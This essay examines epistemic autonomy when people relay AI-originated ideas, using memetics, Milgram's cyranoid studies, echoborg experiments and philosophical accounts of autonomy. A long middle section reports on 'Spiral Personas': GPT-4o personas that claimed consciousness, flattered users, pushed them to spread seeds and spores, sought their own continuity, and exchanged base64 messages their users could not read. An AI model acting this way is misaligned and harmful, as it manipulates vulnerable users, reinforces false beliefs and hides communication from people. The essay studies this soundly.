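# When People Carry Ideas That Came From AI: Epistemic Autonomy and How Its Loss Could Be Measured

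## Ideas that come from someone or something else

Epistemic autonomy is self-government in forming, keeping and revising one's beliefs, though philosophers disagree about what it requires. People have always taken most of their opinions from parents, teachers, newspapers and friends. Now they also use chatbots to draft letters, look things up and argue, and some of the words, arguments and beliefs they then pass to one another began as a chatbot's output. This raises the questions of when carrying such an idea reduces a person's autonomy, when it is ordinary learning, and how to measure the difference.

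Suppose a school board invites letters on standardised testing, and Mara, a teacher with no firm view on it, writes one with an AI assistant. The assistant's draft contains an argument that is new to her: once a school's standing depends on its scores, teachers spend their time on whatever the test covers, and the scores stop showing how much the pupils know. She rewrites some sentences, cuts a paragraph and sends the letter. By then she opposes standardised testing. She later uses the argument to convince two colleagues who have never used the assistant.

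One can tell this as the story of a teacher who learned something and shared it. One can also tell it as the story of a machine that moved three people's opinions in the course of one drafting session. Both versions fit, because the story as told runs together four questions:

1. Where did the idea begin?
2. Does Mara believe it?
3. On what basis does she believe it?
4. Does she pass it on?

Answering any one of these leaves the others open. Mara might have sent the letter to please her head teacher without believing it, in which case the argument reached the board without anyone believing it first. She might also have believed it and kept quiet. If she believed it, she may have checked the argument against her own year and remembered the poetry unit she dropped in March to make room for practice papers, or she may have accepted it because the draft was fluent and confident and she was tired.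 The letter would read the same either way, and her colleagues would hear the same speech.

### Origins, vectors and influence

Here, an *idea* is anything a person can get from a source and pass on to someone else: a claim, an argument, or a turn of phrase. To *believe* a claim is to take it as true, and to reason and act accordingly. The *origin* of an idea is the person or system that produced it at the start of the chain through which it reached its current holder. A *vector* is a person through whom an idea that began elsewhere reaches other people. To *relay* an idea or wording is to pass it on, whether or not one believes it. Mara relayed the argument twice, on paper and in the staff room, and was its vector both times. The term "vector" is not pejorative, and it applies equally to a chemistry teacher who teaches the periodic table.

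The biologist Richard Dawkins recalled one such chain in Time. As a schoolboy he started a craze for making paper junks, a type of Chinese sailing boat. He had learned the design from his father, who had picked it up at the same school 25 years earlier, during an almost identical craze started by the school matron. The matron had left long before the second craze, and the boys who learned the design from Dawkins didn't need to know that she existed. Dawkins could trace the design no further back than her, though presumably someone had taught her too.

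The start of the chain is even harder to identify when an AI system is involved. Developers train these systems on enormous amounts of human writing, and critics of school testing were making Mara's argument long before chatbots existed. If a system reproduces a passage by one identifiable writer, that writer is the origin. But if it composes an argument from patterns in many texts, nobody can name the earlier author, and it makes sense to call the system the origin. Mara's assistant composed its draft this way, so it counts as the origin of the argument as she encountered it.

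A source *influences* a belief if the person would not have held that belief, or would have held it less firmly, without the source. The origin of an idea may therefore have little influence. Suppose Mara's union was about to send every member a leaflet with the same argument. Her idea still came from the assistant, but she would have believed the same thing by the end of the month anyway.

A source can also influence a belief through the ideas it leaves out. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), describes "agenda control", in which an AI system has no vote but shapes the options people see. People don't notice that an option is missing if they never saw it. Boudreaux and his colleague Alvin Moon built their mathematical model for groups that make decisions together, so applying the idea to one person's beliefs is a further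 step, though it seems a small one. If the assistant had left out the best argument for testing (that a common exam can expose a school that neglects its pupils), Mara would have had no argument for testing to relay, and that omission might explain her view better than anything in the draft.

### Memes, and Sperber's objection

The picture of people as carriers of ideas draws heavily on biology. In *Memes*, chapter 11 of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins (1976) argued that life evolves wherever there are replicators, things that make copies of themselves and survive at different rates. Genes are one kind, and he proposed that human culture contains another, which he named the meme, a unit of cultural transmission or imitation. His examples included tunes, catch-phrases, clothes fashions and ways of building arches. A meme does well when its copies are long-lasting, numerous and accurate.

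The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, summarizing an earlier draft of the chapter, described what happens when someone plants a fertile meme in his mind: "you literally parasitize my brain, turning it into a vehicle for the meme's propagation". He compared this to the way a virus uses the machinery of a host cell, and he meant the comparison as more than a figure of speech.

Biologists who wondered why a custom survives had looked for some benefit to the people who practise it, or to their genes. Dawkins answered that a cultural trait may have evolved as it has simply because that is advantageous to the trait itself. He gave a small example in the notes he added in 1989. Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but almost everybody sings "For the sake of auld lang syne". Dawkins suspects this is because the hissing *s* and sharp *k* of "sake" carry across a crowded room, so a child trying to join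 in picks up the wrong version even if most of the singers have the right one. The child wants to sing the correct words but has no way of knowing which those are, and never compares the two versions to choose between them.

Dawkins, who described memes as parasitising the brain, did not think all ideas spread like infections. He held that a scientific idea spreads according to how acceptable scientists find it, and he ended the chapter with the hope that people, who alone have conscious foresight, can defy the memes of their own indoctrination. So even in his theory, we can't tell just from the fact that someone carries an idea whether they do so for good reasons.

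Dawkins also saw where the theory was weak. Evolution by copying needs accurate copies, and he admitted to being on "shaky ground" on this point. He had taken ideas from the biologist Robert Trivers and was passing them on to his readers, changed to suit his own purposes and blended with other people's ideas. He responded by defining an idea-meme as whatever is common to all the brains that understand a theory. Two biologists may picture Darwinism quite differently, but under this definition the differences are not part of the meme.

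The French anthropologist and cognitive scientist Dan Sperber thinks the problem goes deeper than inaccurate copies. *An Epidemiology of Representations* (Sperber, 2005) describes listeners as interpreting what a speaker says, rather than copying her thought as a "xerox machine" would. Her words cannot fully encode the thought, but they give the listener evidence of it. He interprets that evidence using what he already knows and the situation they are both in, and forms a thought of his own. Imitation works in a similar way. Someone who watches a friend cook a soufflé wants to make a good soufflé, not to reproduce the friend's exact gestures or the dish's defects. Differences between the two soufflés are not copying errors, because the second cook was not trying to make a copy.

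*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives two everyday examples of learning that involves more than copying. A lecturer misspells a word, and a student taking notes writes it correctly. Copying would have preserved the mistake. A child learning the word "dog" can roughly imitate the sound, but she cannot observe the meaning, so she has to work out from a remark about one terrier that the word covers all dogs and no cats. Claidière and colleagues add that other people's behaviour may trigger something already latent in the observer, as when laughter spreads round a room.

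But songs, recipes and ideologies do stay recognisable for generations. Sperber explains this by what he calls cultural attractors rather than by faithful copying. People rebuild what they receive, and because their minds and circumstances are alike, they tend to rebuild it in the same direction. Children hear "red" applied to all sorts of samples and still settle on nearly the same typical red, because human colour vision draws them there. Colour vision doesn't draw people to a typical "crimson" or "indigo" in this way, so they understand those words more variously. Sperber (2000) concludes in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* that two cultural items can be very similar, and linked by a causal chain, without being a case of inheritance by copying, which matters for anyone who hopes to trace ideas.

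The dispute has since narrowed. *Replicate after reading*, a reply to Sperber, accepts that his points are important but still defends replication in a purely abstract sense, as replication of information regardless of its material form. Scott-Phillips reports that both main schools in the study of cultural evolution agree that people reconstruct what they receive, but disagree about how much this matters. Mainstream models mostly leave reconstruction out, while Sperber's school thinks any properly causal explanation must include it. Dawkins's original version has little support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007, revised 2023) notes that, apart from the memeticists, few researchers in the field believe that cultural replicators are widespread.

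Sperber's account fits the staff room much better than Humphrey's does. One colleague listens to Mara and thinks of the science practicals he gave up last spring. The other thinks of her son, who was sick before every exam. Both now oppose testing, and each has a consideration that was in neither Mara's speech nor the assistant's draft. A catch-phrase such as "teaching to the test" might pass down the whole chain unchanged, like the sound of "dog", even though each person who repeats it holds a somewhat different belief. Shared wording is therefore poor evidence of shared belief, and people can also hold the same belief without using the same words, which makes it harder to trace ideas from machines through populations.

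Rebuilding an idea doesn't necessarily make it a person's own in the sense that autonomy requires, because unexamined biases can drive the rebuilding entirely. The child who settles on a typical red never consults her reasons. The colleague with the anxious son may have fitted Mara's argument to an old grievance without asking whether it was any good. Sperber shows that listeners do much to rebuild the ideas they hear, but this doesn't settle whether they judge them.

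### Why outside origin cannot itself be the loss

The simplest theory of what might be wrong in Mara's case is that the idea was not hers. On this theory, because the idea came from outside, she is to that extent governed by something else.

The theory rules out far too much. Mara did not work out for herself that the Earth goes round the Sun, that her grandmother was born in Leeds or that vaccines prevent measles. She learned most of her subject from books, and most of how to teach it from other teachers. She could not avoid this influence by trusting only her own observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's distinction between social and individual learning, notes that what an individual human learns is rarely free from the influence of others. Even someone who investigates the world alone does so among buildings, tools, crops and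 animals that earlier people shaped, so what she learns depends on what they left behind.

The same is true of whatever Mara thought before she opened the assistant. If she vaguely tolerated standardised tests, she probably did so because she had sat them and worked among people who took them for granted. The assistant's argument replaced an attitude that had also come from outside. Anyone who says she lost autonomy because her new view came from outside has to explain what autonomy she had when she held the old one.

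So getting an idea from outside cannot by itself be a loss of epistemic autonomy. If it were, almost nobody would have any autonomy to lose, and the term would no longer distinguish a student who follows a proof from a man who repeats a slogan. Calling autonomy a myth would give up that distinction without explaining why it seemed worth drawing. A more promising approach is to look at what else may differ between cases: how the person got the idea, what they did with it, why they still hold it, and whether they would drop it if it lost its support. Origin may still matter indirectly, for example because some sources are less reliable or leave fewer traces.

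### What is different about AI

Even if people normally get their beliefs second-hand, three differences may justify paying more attention to a chatbot than to a newspaper or a persuasive relative. Each difference has partial precedents.

A few AI systems answer a very large number of people. Adam Fry, who leads consumer product for ChatGPT at OpenAI, put the chatbot's audience in the autumn of 2026 at 1.2 billion people a week, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. This is the company's own count, and it includes people who wanted a picture or a piece of code as well as people who wanted to know what to think. Fry also said that over the past year users had moved into questions about health and finance, where a wrong belief can do harm. Broadcasters and large religions have also had huge audiences, but a chatbot's influence can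 be harder to detect. If a thousand viewers repeat something from the same television programme, it is fairly easy to discover that they all watched it. But a school board could mistake letters from a thousand teachers for independent agreement if a chatbot had drafted them all with the same argument in different words.

A chatbot also writes new text, whereas a newspaper prints what a journalist wrote and a traditional search engine directs users to pages that somebody published. The paragraph Mara read may never have existed before she asked for it. If so, no author believed it, and no other readers had had the chance to object to it. Ghostwriters and rumour-mongers also produce text without believing it, but they have to be paid or otherwise motivated, and they work at human speed.

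Finally, an assistant adapts what it says to the listener. Its reply depends on the question, how the user phrased it and what came earlier in the conversation, whereas a pamphlet is the same for every reader. If Mara had objected that tests help poor children, the next paragraph could have addressed that objection. Good tutors and salesmen also adapt in this way, but only to a few people at a time. Some newer products do not wait for a question. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes personal agents called dots, which run continuously, monitor a user's connected email and calendar, and flag changes the user may have missed. Such an agent affects what its user attends to before she has formed a question, which is close to Boudreaux's agenda control.

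These differences affect how far one source's errors and omissions can spread, and how hard it is to notice that they have a common source. They don't show that people who use such systems believe things for worse reasons. A source that responds to objections may help a person reason better than a pamphlet could, and a patient tutor for everyone who cannot afford one would be a gain on almost any account of autonomy. The differences also affect some people in the chain more than others. Mara could question the assistant, ask for the other side, or at least remember that she was reading a machine's draft. Her two colleagues heard the argument from someone they know and like, in her voice and with her examples, so they have no reason to think an assistant was involved unless she mentions it.

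## People who pass on an AI's words

When Mara argued in the staff room against testing, her colleagues assumed she believed what she was saying. She did, but people can pass on an argument without believing it, and her colleagues would have heard the same one even if she hadn't believed it.

Someone who relays words usually makes a commitment that other people can fairly hold her to. A courier who delivers a sealed letter is responsible only for delivering it. An interpreter has to understand what she passes on and is responsible for translating it accurately, but not for whether it is true. A spokesperson commits her employer to what she says. She can privately think the policy is foolish, but she does wrong if she announces something she knows is untrue. A man who posts an AI's text under his own name commits himself to it, because readers take it as his opinion, and admitting that he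 only skimmed it doesn't undo that commitment. A convinced advocate makes the same public commitment and also believes what he says.

Speakers commit themselves more to the claim as we move from the courier to the advocate, but they don't necessarily believe it more. The courier might agree with every line of the letter if he opened it, and the man who posted the AI's text might have no opinion at all, though he looks exactly like the advocate to his readers. To tell those two apart, we would have to see how each behaves away from that audience, such as whether he reasons from the claim in other conversations or still holds it once repeating it stops winning him approval.

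### Milgram's cyranoids

Listeners rarely ask which of these roles a speaker is playing. The psychologist Stanley Milgram, best known for his experiments on obedience to authority, explored this from 1977 until his death in 1984 (Holmes and Pick, 2019, *Voices off*). He called his speakers "cyranoids", after the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which a poet feeds lines to a handsome but tongue-tied soldier courting the woman they both love.

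Milgram sat out of sight, listened to a conversation through a microphone and spoke replies into a radio transmitter. The cyranoid heard him through an earpiece and repeated each reply aloud almost as he said it, a technique called speech shadowing. *Developing the cyranoid method*, a thesis by Kevin Corti that draws on Milgram's papers at Yale, reports that people can shadow unfamiliar speech with a delay of about a quarter of a second, and that some of Milgram's participants managed well enough after a few minutes' rehearsal.

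In one pilot study, 20 adults each talked with one of four cyranoids, aged 16 to 32, about personal matters and politics. Afterwards, none agreed that the other person had been repeating messages heard over a radio. In another, panels of up to six teachers interviewed two boys, aged 11 and 12, to judge their intelligence. One boy answered for himself while the other repeated Milgram's answers, and the boys swapped roles between panels. No teacher worked out what was unusual about the interviews. One noticed an earpiece but thought the boy might be hard of hearing.

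The teachers did rate one of the boys higher when he spoke for Milgram, though not always by as much as one might expect when a professor was supplying the answers. In art he rose from eighth-grade to twelfth-grade standard, but in social studies only from ninth to tenth. Milgram had hoped for questions about Freud or Wittgenstein, but some of the teachers stuck to fractions and parts of speech. They thought they were talking to a child and chose their questions accordingly, which limited what Milgram could convey through him.

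Milgram never formally published these studies. The first had no comparison group, and he reported selected excerpts from what listeners wrote rather than a systematic analysis. Corti and his colleague Alex Gillespie later repeated both pilots with control groups in which the speaker used his own words. *Revisiting Milgram's cyranoid method* reports that listeners still took the cyranoid for one person speaking independently. Discover's *Cyranoids* points out that the listeners had never met the speaker or the source. This limitation matters for Mara, because a friend might notice that the words were out of character. But friends might also assume that whatever a person says is the sort of thing she would say.

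Listeners may be better at separating a speaker from the words when they are told that the words are someone else's. Andrea Martin, one of Milgram's students, showed people a video of a person giving typically liberal or typically conservative answers, and told some of them that this person was only repeating another person's words. She expected even these viewers to attribute the views to the speaker. According to Corti, her results didn't support this. A single master's thesis that failed to find an effect is weak evidence, but it leaves open the hopeful possibility that Milgram's listeners could have made the distinction if they had known.

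None of these studies measured how repeating the words affected the cyranoid. Milgram wondered how weeks or months of shadowing would affect a person, and Corti suggests using the method to test whether people who have to voice an opinion they don't hold come to hold it. If they do, Mara might have come to believe what her letter said by the time she posted it, even if she wrote it only to please her head teacher.

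### A chatbot in the earpiece

In *A truly human interface* (2015), Corti and Gillespie put a chatbot in Milgram's place and called the person who spoke its words an "echoborg". Their three experiments used chatbots that are now dated. The main one, Cleverbot, drew its replies from past conversations with internet users and could not sustain a coherent discussion for long. In two of the experiments, a researcher typed the participant's words into the chatbot and read its answers into a microphone, so the echoborg typically took four to six seconds to reply.

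In the first experiment, 41 participants questioned a chatbot and a person for ten minutes and then said which was which. All 21 who read the answers on a screen got it right, and so did 18 of the 20 who heard two women speak the answers aloud. But the chatbot seemed more human when a person spoke its answers, with an average rating of about 4 out of 10 compared with about 2 on the screen.

In the second experiment, the researchers told 58 participants that they would talk either to someone relaying a chatbot's words or to someone pretending to be a chatbot, without saying which. The words always came from the chatbot. Of the 30 participants who read them on a screen, 11 thought a person was pretending, compared with 22 of the 28 who sat opposite a woman speaking them.

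The third is closest to ordinary life, because the researchers didn't mention computers. They told 41 participants they would be talking to another volunteer. Afterwards, 14 of the 21 who had read the replies on a screen said they felt they had been talking to a machine, compared with 3 of the 20 who had met the woman in person. But 15 of those 20 suspected that she was acting or following a script. The in-person group rated her no more human-like than the screen group rated the text, and felt less comfortable during the conversation.

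Most of these listeners noticed that the woman didn't mean what she said, but they didn't guess where her words came from. They attributed the oddness to her instead, and Gillespie and Corti add in *The Body That Speaks* that some thought she had a personality disorder, such as social anxiety. The laboratory may have encouraged the suspicion that she was acting, since people who volunteer for psychology experiments half expect a trick. In a follow-up with Cleverbot, *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents* found that people were more likely to try to clear up misunderstandings when the chatbot appeared to be human, which suggests that listeners work harder to understand a machine's words when they think the words are a person's.

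The 2015 percentages aren't a reliable guide to people who relay today's chatbots. Cleverbot's clumsiness was the listeners' main clue that something was wrong, and neither a fluent assistant nor Mara would give that clue. Mara had read the argument, liked it and put it in her own words before she reached the staff room. Her listeners would probably miss the source at least as often as Corti and Gillespie's did and have less reason to doubt her sincerity, but this is a guess from old experiments with much worse chatbots.

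### The Spiral Personas

The speakers in these experiments repeated a machine's words because a researcher asked them to. In 2025, some people began doing so on their own initiative. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes Reddit users who each posted long texts on behalf of a chatbot that claimed to be conscious. Lopez called the characters these chatbots played "Spiral Personas" because their writing kept returning to spirals and recursion.

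Lopez set out to learn what chatbots were saying to people who became psychotic while using them. She went through "hundreds if not thousands" of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and concluded that psychosis was the exception among them. She did the work by hand, without AI assistance, in case the AI sabotaged the results.

She describes a typical sequence in which each stage lasts roughly a month, though she warns that the timing and order vary. In April 2025 a user, nearly always of ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, reports that their AI has "awakened". In May the user introduces the persona on Reddit, and the two begin posting as a pair, or "dyad", often with a joint signature. Posts about the user's previous interests taper off. In June the pair start a project. By July some accounts post almost nothing but AI text, including long exchanges in which two users paste their chatbots' messages to each other.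 The activity declines in August, around the time that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Users campaigned for the model and got it back within days.

Many of the projects involve spreading or preserving personas. A "seed" is a short prompt intended to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked, even on the newer GPT-5. A "spore" is a record of a particular persona that lets a user restore it in a new conversation or move it to another company's model. Other pairs founded forums, campaigned for AI rights or wrote manifestos, sometimes saying they wanted to get their ideas into the training data of future models.

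It is unclear how often projects occurred. Lopez's 2025 post calls the project "a very consistent development", but her later article, CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026), says that projects occurred in about 30% of cases. She may have first meant that the projects resembled one another, or she may have taken the most developed cases as typical. The percentage is safer to rely on, and it implies that most of these users never started a project. It is still a rough figure, because she doesn't give the number of cases or say what counted as a project.

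These users also moved between the roles of courier, spokesperson and advocate. In one exchange, two personas switched to base64, an encoding that turns text into letters and digits that people can't read at sight. Lopez decoded the messages, but the users who pasted them presumably had no idea what they said, so they were acting as couriers. One user joked, in a comment that CivAI quotes, that people were becoming "copy and paste bots". Users who shared manifestos often added that they knew little about the subject, rather as a spokesperson might hint at private doubts. The campaigners for AI rights mostly seem to have meant what they posted, as advocates do. A user could even be certain that the AI was conscious and trust it as a source, but be unable to believe or disbelieve its latest message because they didn't yet know what it said.

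Lopez's sample shows that these accounts existed and what was posted on them, but it is much weaker evidence about causes. She was looking for a pattern on sites where people post publicly, and she had no control group of similar GPT-4o users whose chatbots never "awakened". She lists heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but her data can't show whether these are any more common among the affected users than among other people who discuss AI consciousness online.

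Account histories allow a comparison of the same person before and after, but by her rough guess about three in ten of the accounts were new and so have no earlier history. CivAI also reports that about half of the accounts she tracked have stopped posting spiral material since GPT-4o was withdrawn. The change of model may have caused this, or users may have lost interest after a few months. And if a chatbot wrote the posts, they are poor evidence of what its user was thinking.

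Estimates of the number of people affected differ by a factor of several hundred. Her own ran from about 2,000 to tens of thousands. One reader thought more than a million was plausible, because most people write little or nothing online, so there could be hundreds of users who never posted for every one who did. But the same reader accepted that a few thousand would be about right if the personas were good at getting their users to promote them, since most cases would then be visible. The estimate therefore depends on how much these personas change people's posting habits, which nobody can learn by looking only at people who post.

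### What the parasite claim says

Lopez thinks the most likely explanation for the personas is parasitism that nobody planned, though she also considers that they might be more or less what they claim to be, with wishes for company and continuity, or early attempts at a takeover. By parasitism she means that a persona leads its user to do things that produce more such personas, and that the user is worse off as a result. This doesn't require the chatbot to have intentions, just as biological parasites needn't have any. She is mainly concerned that the persona reinforces false beliefs, including users' inflated ideas of their own importance. She calls a persona that only does this sycophantic, and calls it a parasite when the process also helps such personas multiply. She doesn't think all personas are harmful, and reports effects ranging from preventing a suicide to causing one.

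An idea can harm the person who carries it and still spread well, because the harm slows the spread only if it stops that person from passing the idea on. Suppose one AI persona leaves its user healthy and prompts one post a month for ten months, while another exhausts its user within two months but prompts ten posts a month. The harmful persona produces twenty posts and the harmless one ten, so if the posts are equally effective, the harmful persona spreads twice as far.

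*Persona Parasitology* (2026), an essay that builds on Lopez's post, asks what else should be true if the comparison with parasites holds. Lopez treats the persona as the parasite, but the essay argues that the parasite is the pattern of information being copied, which can exist in both models and people, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could then be sincerely friendly while the pattern behind it harmed the people who carried it.

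On this account, the harm a pattern can do and still spread depends on its route. In a long private relationship, the user has to stay well enough to keep coming back. A user who spreads seeds on Reddit only has to function long enough to post them. If the pattern spreads by getting into the training data of a later model, it doesn't matter what happens to the user after the upload. The essay makes four predictions:

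- Variants will specialise, with some suited to lasting private relationships and others to rapid spread on particular platforms or among particular groups.
- Features that help personas to spread, such as requests for continuity, advocacy of AI rights and the making of seeds, will persist, while decorative features such as spirals and alchemical symbols will drift.
- If companies suppress the personas, versions that are harder to recognise will appear within months.
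- Harm will split between many mild cases and some severe ones, with fewer in between.

*Persona Parasitology* also says what would count against the theory. If the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, with the same style and the same kind of follower, that would be evidence against strong selection. If individual personas used several routes at once, the comparison with parasites would be less useful. The essay notes that a small following might not have had enough generations for variants to appear. It also lists differences from biology: text patterns can recombine freely, language models can do something like reasoning about how to spread, and companies replace or retrain the models every few months.

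To test the link between route and harm, researchers would need to find users who never post. A search of Reddit would miss most of the private relationships, which are supposed to be milder, so the phenomenon would look severe whether or not the theory was true.

A more basic problem is that most of the personas may not have spread from person to person. CivAI says that the behaviour usually seemed to appear spontaneously, and that GPT-4o takes up the spiral themes without much encouragement. Hundreds of users could therefore have arrived at the same themes separately by talking to the same model, much as Sperber's children settle on the same typical red. Lopez herself argues that the themes mostly arose independently, because users were upset to find "their" insights on other people's pages. The more often personas arise independently, the less transmission between people is needed to explain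 how common they are.

*Persona Parasitology* replies to this by comparing the patterns to prions, misfolded proteins that can form spontaneously and then make other proteins misfold in the same way. The idea is coherent, but it needs its own evidence that people who come across a seed develop these relationships more often than similar people who don't.

### Whether the users are helping

A reader who replied at length to *The Rise of Parasitic AI* thought the users' behaviour had a simpler explanation. If they believe that a conscious being is in trouble and that posting its messages will help it, their behaviour looks like misguided altruism, and most people who shared the belief might do the same. The reader compared Lopez's account to describing Christianity as a text that infects people and makes them build large halls to read it aloud in, without mentioning that Christians think it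 is true. The reader also thought a theory of spread needs psychology, because chatbots produce countless messages that nobody repeats, so something about the ones people pass on, or about what users believe about them, must explain why they spread.

The same reader asked what the users' "delusional beliefs" were, since the post hardly described any. The sentence now says "false beliefs", a weaker and probably fairer charge. Lopez answered that she hadn't wanted to expose or psychoanalyse individuals. She agreed that the users acted mostly out of ordinary motives such as altruism and curiosity, though she thought a sense of importance encouraged by the AI also drove them. But she didn't think good motives made the personas any less parasitic, since an ant infected with *Cordyceps*, a fungus that takes over its behaviour, might feel happy and want to share the feeling, and the fungus would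 still be a parasite.

She is right that the two descriptions can both be true, because "parasite" describes effects and "altruist" describes motives. A user's altruism might be what makes the persona spread. Still, some observations would favour one reading over the other.

The most direct test is whether the users come to harm. Researchers could follow them for a year alongside similar people who had taken up some other absorbing interest, and compare the two groups' sleep, work and friendships. If the users did no worse, the parasite claim would be false by its own definition, whatever their motives. If they did worse, the claim could still be true, even if they had posted out of altruism.

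Another test is whether users keep posting after they stop believing that the AI is conscious. If the belief drives the posting, the posting should stop too. If people carry on out of habit, or because the attention is hard to give up, altruism explains less. CivAI quotes a user who had thought for six months that their AI might be conscious. A newer model from another company gave more sceptical answers about ChatGPT's claims, ChatGPT then replied that it had been trying to please, and the user's belief collapsed. Another user apologised for all their posts after deciding that none of the claims in them were accurate. Both cases suggest that belief mattered. But people who publicly announce a change of mind may not be typical, and the first user may only have switched from trusting one chatbot to trusting another. Lopez suspects that ChatGPT's admission was itself sycophantic.

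Researchers could also test whether users respond to the needs of the being they think they are helping. Someone who posts to save an AI from deletion should post less after learning that it is safe. Anthropic has committed to not deleting its models' weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model, so altruists who know this should campaign less for the survival of Anthropic's models than for GPT-4o's. If users who know this campaigned just as hard for both, that would be evidence against the idea that altruism fully explains their behavior.

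The cleanest test would be an experiment that gave people seeds with and without the AI's claim to be conscious. If only the seeds with the claim led people to post on the AI's behalf, belief in its consciousness would be the cause. Lopez considered introducing volunteers to seeds, but realized that the warning needed for informed consent would probably screen out the most susceptible people or put them on guard.

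Even if altruism explains the posting, it doesn't explain how the users came to believe there was someone to help. One user might have read the arguments about machine consciousness and found them persuasive, while another might have heard from a chatbot every night for a month that he was the one who had woken it.

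## What epistemic autonomy requires

Most philosophers would say that a user persuaded by the arguments about machine consciousness governs his own opinions better than one who took his chatbot's word for it. They disagree about why, and their reasons lead to different conclusions about less dramatic cases such as Mara's.

Some of the disagreement about epistemic autonomy is over what the term means. Matheson and Lougheed show in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on the subject, that some writers use it to mean relying only on oneself and then argue that this has no value. Others build good judgement into the definition, so that a person who thinks for herself badly doesn't count as autonomous. The question that remains is what has to be true of a person and her belief for her to be governing herself in holding it. This section compares five answers.

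Suppose two versions of Mara both accept the conclusion of the assistant's argument, that test scores stop showing how much pupils know once a school's standing depends on them. The first checks the argument. She remembers the poetry unit she dropped, and notices that her pupils' scores went up that year while their essays got no better. The second is tired and accepts the argument because it reads well. She would give up the belief if somebody showed her good figures against it, and she would be embarrassed to learn that the writing had persuaded her.

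Mara's colleague, the science teacher, knows that tests crowd out other work because he has lost practicals to them, but he can't tell what this does to the scores. He takes Mara's word on that because she has analysed the school's results for years and is usually right about them. The colleague with the anxious son is simply furious about exams. No evidence about scores would change her view in either direction, and she wouldn't mind being told that it came from anger.

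### Thinking for oneself

In his 1784 essay on the question "What is Enlightenment?", Kant defined immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. He blamed people for it when they had the understanding and lacked only the resolution and courage to use it. He complained that people find it convenient to have a book that understands for them, a spiritual adviser who has a conscience for them and a doctor who judges their diet.

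A person could meet Kant's definition and still take guidance now and then. Under the strictest version of the ideal, which Elizabeth Fricker (2006) describes, a person "takes no one else's word for anything" and accepts only what she has found out with her own faculties. Sandy Goldberg's (2013) looser version requires a person to have reasons, appreciate their significance and be able to explain how they bear on her judgement.

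One argument for self-reliance is that someone who understands why a claim is true can also see where it stops being true. If Mara checked the argument, she knows that it depends on the school having something to lose, so she can tell that it doesn't apply to a spelling quiz whose results never leave the classroom. If she was too tired to check, she may start opposing spelling quizzes too.

Fricker nevertheless thinks that nobody with human limits should aim at this. We have little time, see only a small part of the world, and often have good evidence that someone else is better placed to know something. A person who never took the word of people better placed to know might suspect everyone, without evidence, of lying or blundering. Or she might be unable to grasp that other people know things, or accept that they know better and still not believe them. Fricker calls such a person "either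 paranoid, or severely cognitively lacking, or deeply rationally incoherent". John Hardwig (1985) similarly concluded that if he pursued self-reliance in everything, his beliefs would be "uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational".

Insisting on thinking for oneself can also be a moral fault. Matheson and Lougheed mention people who distrust reports of sexual harassment because the reports differ from their own experience.

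A defender can narrow the claim. Joseph Shieber (2010) argues that Kant's advice should cover only philosophical, moral and mathematical matters, and many philosophers find it odd to adopt a moral view on someone's say-so but normal to let an archaeologist date a pot. School testing raises both kinds of question. Mara can rely on people who study tests to tell her what happens to scores under pressure, but she might reasonably be expected to decide for herself how much a poetry unit is worth.

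The Mara who checked meets even Fricker's strict description, at least for her own school, because she followed the argument herself and no longer needs the assistant. The others don't meet it. The tired Mara took the assistant's word, and the science teacher took Mara's. The furious colleague has a good reason to dislike exams, but no reason of her own to believe the claim about scores that she now repeats.

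### Standing behind a belief

Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin explained autonomy by a person's attitude to her own desires. An addict may want a drug and also wish he didn't want it, and Frankfurt thought such a man does not take the drug of his own free will. Later theories differ on which attitude the addict lacks. Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, lists three versions: the person wants to have the desire that moves her, or takes it to be a reason for acting, or at least isn't alienated from it.

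Roughly, a person would hold a belief autonomously if, after reflecting on it and on her grounds for it, she endorses it without reservation and it fits with the rest of what she thinks. Endorsing a belief has to mean judging it well supported. A father may badly want to believe that his son didn't steal the money, but wanting to believe it doesn't make it his considered opinion.

One advantage of this account is that people don't have to undo their upbringing. They only have to examine the beliefs it gave them and decide which to keep. The account also explains the case of a man who knows that the lift is safe but can't stop thinking that the cable will snap, because he has the thought without endorsing it.

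Killmister argues that all endorsement theories struggle with what she calls "Woody Allen cases", and proposes separating two forms of endorsement that both contribute to autonomy. Beliefs seem to need a similar distinction. If the evidence against the son becomes overwhelming, the father may accept that his son did it and hate believing it. He is then estranged, in one sense, from a belief he holds for excellent reasons.

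By this standard, nearly everyone in the staff room is autonomous. The next morning, the tired Mara would say that she has thought about her letter and agrees with it, and her furious colleague would have no doubts either. But whatever changes a belief may also change what its holder thinks of it. Frankfurt accepted this consequence. In a passage that Mele (2025) quotes in *Moral Responsibility*, he wrote that if a man is wholeheartedly behind a desire, then as far as his responsibility is concerned "it really does not matter how he got that way". Dworkin did require the reflection itself to be free of manipulation, but applying that requirement means asking how the person got that way.

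### How the belief came about

Mele's case of Ann and Beth, from his book *Autonomous Agents* (1995), is the standard argument that a person's past matters to her autonomy. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth is just as gifted, but after years of careful thought she has decided that other things matter more than work. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. Without telling either woman, he hires brainwashers who erase Beth's priorities overnight and install Ann's. Beth wakes up eager to work, and when she reflects on her new values, she endorses them as warmly as Ann does.

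The two women now match in every respect an endorsement theorist would consider, yet only Ann's devotion to philosophy seems to be her own. The difference must lie outside their present states of mind, probably in how each came to value philosophy. It also matters that Beth can't give up her new values. Mele calls a value "unsheddable" over a period if the person can neither get rid of it nor significantly weaken it in that time.

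John Christman turned the idea into a general condition. On his account, an attitude is autonomous if the person would not reject it, or feel alienated from it, after learning how it came about, provided nothing is distorting her reflection at the time.

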